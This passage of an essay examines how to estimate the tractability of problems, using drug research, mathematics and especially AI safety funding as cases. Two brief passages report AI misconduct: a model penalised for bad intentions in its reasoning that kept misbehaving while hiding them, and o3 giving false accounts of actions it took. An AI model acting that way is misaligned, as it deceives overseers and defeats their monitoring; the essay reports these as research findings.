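Whether these returns are logarithmic depends on how progress is measured. Forty years at that pace is 20 doublings of density, and a 25-fold increase in researchers is about 4.6 doublings of effort, so each doubling of effort went with about 4.3 doublings of density. Returns are logarithmic if every doubling of density counts as an equal amount of progress, but they look steeply increasing if progress is measured in transistors, because each doubling of effort went with a roughly twentyfold increase in density. Choosing between these measures requires a judgement about how much good the chips do.

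Experience curves raise a similar difficulty. In the standard version, each doubling of the number of units ever produced cuts the cost per unit by a fixed percentage. If the cut is 20%, a product that costs $100 falls to $80, then $64, then about $51, so each doubling saves fewer dollars than the last. The fixed percentage matches the wording of 80,000 Hours' definition that refers to "the remaining problem", but the dollars saved per unit do not grow logarithmically with production. The curves also describe experience gained through production, much of which is not direct effort on any social problem.

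In cancer research, the number of lives saved per clinical trial, relative to population, fell nearly eightfold over 30 years, according to a draft by Bloom and colleagues. That is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but the returns would be logarithmic only if the total number of trials ever run had also risen about eightfold. A larger rise would mean that returns diminished more slowly than a logarithm implies, and a smaller rise that they diminished faster. According to The Incidental Economist, the most likely cause is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, since their skills and tools have, if anything, improved.

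All of these studies follow one field through time, whereas people who use the three factors mostly compare different fields at one time. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* uses the logarithm to make such a comparison and concludes that the 100th person on a problem is likely to make a much larger difference than the 10,000th. If returns were exactly logarithmic, the 100th person would make 100 times the difference. That is a fair reading of what happened within the drug industry, but it is less secure when comparing a field of 100 people with a different field of 10,000, because the larger field may have attracted more people because it had more useful work to do.

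### Conjectures, and a new kind of mathematician

Kwa, who proposed the hundredfold range for tractability, offers evidence from mathematics. The number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, yet they seem to prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year. Kwa infers that returns to mathematical effort are roughly logarithmic.

The inference is nearly right, but proving a constant percentage of *open* conjectures each year gives a slightly different curve from logarithmic returns. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematicians prove 1% of the open conjectures each year and that total effort doubles every 20 years. Each doubling then settles about 18% of the conjectures still open, whereas logarithmic returns require each doubling to settle 18% of the original list. The two curves are hard to distinguish over one or two doublings, but after five, 37% of the original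 list remains in the first case and only 9% in the second. Growth in the profession also does not mean that each conjecture received exponentially more attention, because a larger profession poses more conjectures.

One of Kwa's examples of a really difficult problem was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kwa thought that a thousandfold increase in resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of proving it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,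 November 2026).

The proof shows that the problem was solvable in principle, so anyone who scored it near zero because it might be impossible was mistaken. But it does not test Kwa's figure, which concerned the effect of a thousandfold increase in resources. The proof came from a new kind of worker rather than from a thousand times as many mathematicians, and there is no agreed way to convert that worker's effort into mathematician-hours, so the proof cannot be placed on the graph's horizontal axis. Even with a conversion, a single success would do little to distinguish a 5% chance per doubling from a 20% chance.

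In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so slow tasks hold back the rest. The effect of AI on the pace of progress depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. For a small improvement in the machines, the percentage gain in the pace of progress equals the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If that share is 20%, a 1% improvement in the machines speeds up progress by 0.2%.

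Even large improvements in machines can speed up progress only up to a limit. If the bottleneck parameter in Jones's equation is −1, and machines can do half the tasks and start out exactly as cost-effective as people, making the machines infinitely good speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.5)², or four, on the same budget. If they can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is a factor of 100. The drug industry before 2010 looks like a case with a low limit, because screening and sequencing became enormously cheaper but the tests that predict what works in patients did not improve as much.

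Jones's equation also has a separate term, φ, for whether research gets harder as a field advances and its easy problems run out. The other terms describe the tools. A graph of output against spending combines both effects, so better tools can fully or partly hide the exhaustion of easy problems. With tools and prices held fixed and φ set at −1, total progress grows with the square root of total spending, so four times the money brings twice the progress. No finite value of φ gives exactly logarithmic returns. Returns always fall more slowly than that, although very negative values come close. The model therefore implies a somewhat smaller penalty for crowded fields than the one 80,000 Hours applies.

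AI research may be a special case, since the systems it produces can do more AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that, if AI automates AI research, this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This could happen even if each doubling of effort still brought the same gain, because the doublings would come faster and faster.

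### Fields that follow a different curve

Some tasks have roughly linear returns, such as Kwa's example of clearing a pile of rubbish from a back yard. If the whole job costs $1,000, doubling spending from $100 to $200 solves 10% of the problem and doubling it from $400 to $800 solves 40%, although each dollar achieves the same in both cases. For such tasks, Kwa suggests dropping neglectedness and multiplying the importance of the problem by the share that each dollar solves. A commenter objected that only so many trucks fit in a yard. This is a reasonable objection if the work must be done quickly, but it matters less if the owner can wait.

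Other problems need a minimum outlay before anything useful happens. One commenter gave the example of the COVID-19 vaccine, where a second million dollars would have made no noticeable difference. The commenter described logarithmic returns as essentially a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem, and thought that far fewer problems actually make logarithmic progress through many small contributions. Early money can still be valuable if it attracts later money, but it was obvious that the vaccine would receive far more than $2 million anyway.

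Very small causes can have a similar threshold. saulius (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, considers the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, on which apparently nobody was working. Whoever starts on such a cause has to build up the knowledge from nothing and probably has to found an organisation in which every employee is a beginner, which makes the neglect less of an advantage than it first looked. Another commenter on Kwa's post had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejected it because there was no organisation to fund.

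80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm, though it accepts that returns can increase in some problem areas. It says increasing returns might occur at very small scales but doubts even this, because the first people to work on a problem also produce valuable information about whether others should follow. It considers increasing returns more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area.

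That distinction helps once a field has several organisations, since a donor can give to one that already has staff and expertise. It helps much less with baitfish, where the first organisation would be the whole field. For a cause that small, it is more useful to compare the money on offer with the cost of the smallest project that could work. The $1 million minimum in 80,000 Hours' scoring rules reduces this problem, because another $1 million is probably enough to start a small charity. But a donor with $20,000 cannot assume that their gift would do a fiftieth as much good as $1 million.

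## How AI safety has been rated

AI safety work tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing disasters as severe as human extinction. Unlike approved drugs or proved conjectures, prevented catastrophes can't be counted, so any figure for the field's solvability rests on judgement.

80,000 Hours published an estimate of AI safety's tractability in 2017, the year it began defining the term as the percentage of a problem solved by doubling resources. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin (2017) gave the problem 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. The scale score reflected a 1 to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years. The neglectedness score reflected about $10 million of annual funding, and Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worked directly on the problem.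 Solvability scored 4 because the charity thought doubling this effort would reduce the existing risk by about 1%.

80,000 Hours had talked to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the donor Jaan Tallinn, the machine learning researcher Jan Leike and several others. Most of the people it named worked on the problem or funded that work, so they were well informed but unlikely to think it hopeless. The 1% is a judgement informed by those conversations, not a calculation. Wiblin wrote that future progress "may be fast, or slow".

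### What 1% per doubling implies

The three scores add up to 27. In 80,000 Hours' conversion table, a total of 28 means that one extra person lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) by 0.001 percentage points. One point less divides the effect by about 3.2, so 27 means roughly 0.0003 percentage points, or three in a million. Working directly from the inputs gives the same answer. A scale score of 15 means a risk of 3.2%, a 101st worker adds 1% to the effort, and 1% × 1% × 3.2% is 0.00032%.

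Three in a million is still about 25,000 lives in expectation across today's 8 billion people, which is why a problem with a solvability of only 1% could be among the charity's top recommendations.

If returns are logarithmic, the same 1% per doubling implies that even very large budgets would leave most of the risk in place. A thousandfold increase in spending, to $10 billion a year, is ten doublings and would remove about 10% of the risk. Halving the risk would take 50 doublings, but spending the entire world's output, roughly $100 trillion a year, would amount to only 23 and remove less than a quarter of it.

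Yet Wiblin also reported a belief that the technical challenge "can probably be overcome if humanity puts in the effort". The two views are partly compatible. The profile put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or less, so it already assumed that the problem would probably either turn out to be easy or be dealt with by companies and governments. Solvability applies only to the cases that would otherwise end badly. Even if doubling resources would prevent catastrophe in only one in a hundred of those cases, humanity's chance of eventually solving the problem need not be small.

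Wiblin also expected "quite rapid progress early on", because the easiest and most useful discoveries were still available. That is harder to reconcile with the score, since the next doubling should then have been one of the most productive, and 1% is surprisingly low for it. At 5% per doubling, the same thousandfold increase would remove half the risk.

### Later profiles

Benjamin Hilton wrote a new profile of AI safety for 80,000 Hours in 2022. He estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10% over the next 100 years, but noted that some experts put it as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. He also estimated that funders had spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks in 2020, and that 300 people worked on them directly, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. He called the problem "moderately tractable" without giving a percentage for solvability,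 and warned that assessments varied enormously.

If the 2017 figure of 1% still held, one more person would lower the risk by 10% × 1% ÷ 300, or 3.3 in a million, using Hilton's numbers. This is almost the same as in 2017, because the estimated risk and workforce had both roughly tripled.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced Hilton's profile with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, according to Zershaaneh's announcement. The new profile focuses on AI systems that might seek power and disempower humanity, and it has no solvability score either. The charity calls work on these risks tractable and supports this with a long list of approaches, from methods for inspecting the inside of a model to rules about who may buy computer chips. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to be a higher priority, although most thought alignment, the problem of giving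 AI systems the goals people intend, was harder than other problems in AI.

To readers who think the problem may be extremely difficult, 80,000 Hours replies that the stakes could justify many more workers even if the chance of success is low. A numerical estimate of solvability would help readers judge this. With a 10% risk and 3,000 people in the field, if doubling the field would solve 1% of the problem, one more person saves about 2,700 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. At 0.01%, the bottom row of the scoring table, the figure is 27. Someone who gives great weight to future generations may want to join the field in either case, but for others the choice could depend on which solvability estimate is right.

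80,000 Hours' 2026 page *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* again describes the work as tractable without giving a percentage. The charity's main reason for optimism there is that people choose to design and deploy AI systems, so they can influence what happens. That is a good reason to think solvability is above zero, but it does not help to choose between 0.1% and 10%.

### Up to five doublings since 2017

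The field has grown enough since Wiblin's profile that one might try to check the profile's tractability rating, but estimates of the field's size vary. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on its staff page, LinkedIn and research output. A commenter noticed that each update had also raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current count might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. 80,000 Hours thinks a few thousand is closer, because the count covers only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety.

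Spending is rising faster. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), donations will be much higher in 2026 than in 2025, with Coefficient Giving more than doubling its contribution. It reports that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025 and that Longview's published total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic plans to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to donate $20–40 million. The 2026 figures for these three funders total about $300 million, though some of the money may go to other causes. This total excludes Coefficient Giving and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

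Growth from 100 people to 1,100 is 3.5 doublings. Growth from 100 people to 3,000, or from $10 million to $300 million, is 4.9 doublings. If each doubling removes 1% of the risk, the extra effort should have removed between 3.5% and 5% of it, lowering a 10% risk to about 9.5%.

Nobody can measure a change that small. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described by 80,000 Hours, AI experts gave an average 3% chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, while the effect to be measured is a twentieth of the total. The charity's own estimate rose between 2017 and 2022, but this doesn't show that safety work failed, because AI also advanced quickly and the estimate might have risen further without that work. The charity also changed its definition of the risk, from a "serious catastrophe" in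 2017 to an existential one in 2022. Testing the 1% figure would require comparing our world with one that had the same AI systems but a smaller safety field.

### Other estimates in the same units

Several people have since made their own estimates of how much a larger field would help. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, originally divided a 10% chance that safety researchers would avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution and that a newcomer should expect to contribute less, because 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of cumulative effort cuts the risk by 5–10%.

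A career calculator on the same forum uses the figure that doubling resources would solve 5% of the problem. It originally combined this with a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, credited to a group of skilled forecasters. In May 2026 a member of that group pointed out that their estimate had been 25%. The calculator's creator conceded that other inputs might also be wrong, so the calculator is more useful for showing how the answer depends on its assumptions than as an estimate.

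Another model on the forum is based on the assumption that a field of 100,000 people would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points compared with no field, with logarithmic returns. Going from one person to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, so each doubling lowers the risk by 1.2 points. With 350 people already at work, one more career lowers it by 49 in a million. Changing the field's ideal size from 100,000 to 10 million people makes little difference, since each doubling would still lower the risk by 0.86 points. The results depend almost entirely on the 20-point figure, and the model includes no evidence for it.

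In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) approaches the question from the value people place on their own lives. As a rule of thumb, he considers it plausible that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its size. At that rate, doubling spending would remove about 0.7% of the risk, close to Wiblin's figure.

| Estimate | Assumed risk | Share of the risk removed by a doubling | Percentage points removed |
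|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | 3.2% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* | 10% (for illustration) | 5–10% | 0.5–1 |
| Career calculator, original risk | 0.75% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Career calculator, corrected risk | 25% | 5% | 1.3 |
| Model with an ideal field of 100,000 | 20% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Jones, rule of thumb | 1% | 0.7% | 0.007 |

The solvability figures differ by a factor of about 14, and the figures in percentage points differ by a factor of nearly 200. Much of the wider spread comes from disagreement about the size of the risk, which belongs under scale. Correcting one input in the career calculator multiplied its final result by 33 but left its solvability figure at 5%.

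The same accounting explains why one person's estimated contribution is 16 times as large in the model with an ideal field as it is under Wiblin's scores. The model assumes about six times the risk and six times the solvability, which together would make the estimate 38 times as large. Its larger workforce divides this by 3.5, and using the slope of the curve instead of the gain from a full doubling multiplies it by 1.44.

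For his main results, Jones replaced the rule of thumb with a curve:

risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, x is the fraction of GDP spent each year, and α measures how effective the spending is. In his baseline, δ is 1%, φ is a half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If the danger arrives after ten years, α is 6.9. The best spending level is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. At that level the elasticity is 0.275, far above the 0.01 he started from.

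The curve implies that doubling current spending of $300 million, about 0.001% of American GDP, would remove only 0.0035% of the risk, which is below the bottom row of 80,000 Hours' table. The elasticity does not reach 0.01 until spending is about 0.3% of GDP, or $85 billion a year.

The cause is the shape of the curve. With logarithmic returns, the first few million dollars buy unusually valuable discoveries. Jones's exponential curve is almost straight at the beginning, so the first million achieves about as much as the thousandth. He chose it to study national spending, and it is a poor guide to what a small field can do. But it shows that a solvability of 1% at today's budget depends on cheap, valuable work being available.

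### Safety work that increases the risk

All of these estimates assume that more safety work reduces the risk. Wiblin warned in 2017 that strategy and policy research can easily do more harm than good, for example by persuading governments that AI offers a strategic advantage and so encouraging an arms race. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* warned that researchers may also overstate progress and give decision-makers a false sense of security, or publish ideas that help dangerous projects, and that fixing small failures may remove the warnings that would have led people to prevent a large one. The commenter also quoted the suggestion that early concern about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies.

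In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider philosophically whether safety efforts could backfire. A small practical example is an experiment, described by 80,000 Hours, in which OpenAI penalised a model for bad intentions that appeared in its written reasoning. The bad behaviour continued, but the reasoning revealed it less clearly.

The scoring table has no row for a doubling of resources that does harm, because the scale is logarithmic and zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. The expected-value rule can still account for possible harm. If a doubling has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 1% and a 10% chance of raising it by 1%, the expected cut is 0.8%, and the score is only 0.2 points lower than for a certain 1% cut. At the same probabilities, the harmful outcome would have to raise the risk by 9% to bring the expected cut to zero.

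One reply to the worry is that people who try to reduce a risk will usually reduce it on balance, even if some make mistakes. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but a weaker one in a field where researchers get little feedback about whether their work helped. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argues instead that with so much at stake, the side effects would have to be very bad to outweigh the benefits. This argument fails when the side effect is itself a higher chance of extinction, because the stakes then multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

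A funder can address the problem by choosing projects that are less likely to backfire. The solvability of a careful donor's next grant may therefore be much higher than that of the field as a whole, which may be close to zero or even negative.

### Deadlines

A common objection in 2017 was that AI safety work was premature, because advanced AI might use completely different methods from those in use then. Wiblin replied that surveys gave perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and that a solution might need a series of insights that had to come one after another. The objection is weaker now that 80,000 Hours thinks very powerful systems could arrive before 2030.

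When a deadline is nearer, each contribution is a larger share of all the work done before it. Suppose the field has spent $1 billion so far and continues to spend $300 million a year. If the danger arrives in two years, the total by then will be $1.6 billion, and an extra $10 million raises it by 0.63%. If it arrives in ten years, the total will be $4 billion, and the same amount raises it by 0.25%. If solvability is the same in both cases, the extra money achieves 2.5 times as much with the two-year deadline.

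Solvability probably depends on the deadline. A two-year deadline rules out long research programmes and students still in training, and 80,000 Hours expects some technical and political problems to take many years. In Jones's model, annual spending should be 16.9% of GDP for a danger five years away and 10.2% for one twenty years away. The shorter programme still removes only 44% of the removable risk, compared with 76% for the longer one.

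The definition of solvability does not include a date, so two raters who give AI safety the same percentage may have different periods in mind. A rater who is unsure when the danger will arrive can estimate solvability separately for an early and a late deadline and weight each estimate by the risk that falls in that period.

### When AI does the research

The neglectedness table counts dollars and full-time staff. Until recently, spending and staff grew roughly together because most of the money went to salaries, but AI systems now do part of the work. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic built a product called Cowork in under two weeks by having its coding tool, Claude Code, write most of the code. It also cites evidence that AI systems can outperform people at AI research tasks with a two-hour limit. Neither example is about safety research, so applying them to solvability is an inference.

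If AI systems count as workers, the size of the field becomes very uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch that companies such as OpenAI had enough hardware for about seven million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI was then good at, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Assigning 1% of the seven million to safety would add 70,000 workers to a field of 3,000 people, or 4.6 doublings. The same share would give 1.2 doublings at the low end of the interval and ten at the high end.

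Labour can also double without any new money. Epoch found in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a constant computing budget can run twice as many copies of an equally capable system every eight months, or 4.5 doublings in three years. Someone who measures effort in dollars would record no growth. Teams that make AI more powerful can use the same efficiency gains, so the risk may grow along with the labour available to reduce it.

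Running more copies of an AI model may not produce proportionally more useful work. 80,000 Hours reports that the output of OpenAI's o3 model sometimes included false accounts of actions it could not take, such as running code on a laptop. A safety team that relied on such a system would have to discard some of its output.

Suppose the team's people produce one unit of useful work a month, and its AI system could produce another. Doubling the computing budget should raise the team's output from 2 units to 3, a gain of 50%. If errors make half of the system's work useless, output rises from 1.5 units to 2, a gain of 33%. In a fully automated team, losing a constant share of the work would not change the percentage gain, because doubling the budget would still double the useful output.

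A rater can make the question specific by asking what a fixed sum, such as another $300 million at today's prices, would achieve. The rater will have to revise the answer whenever a new AI model changes how much research that money buys.
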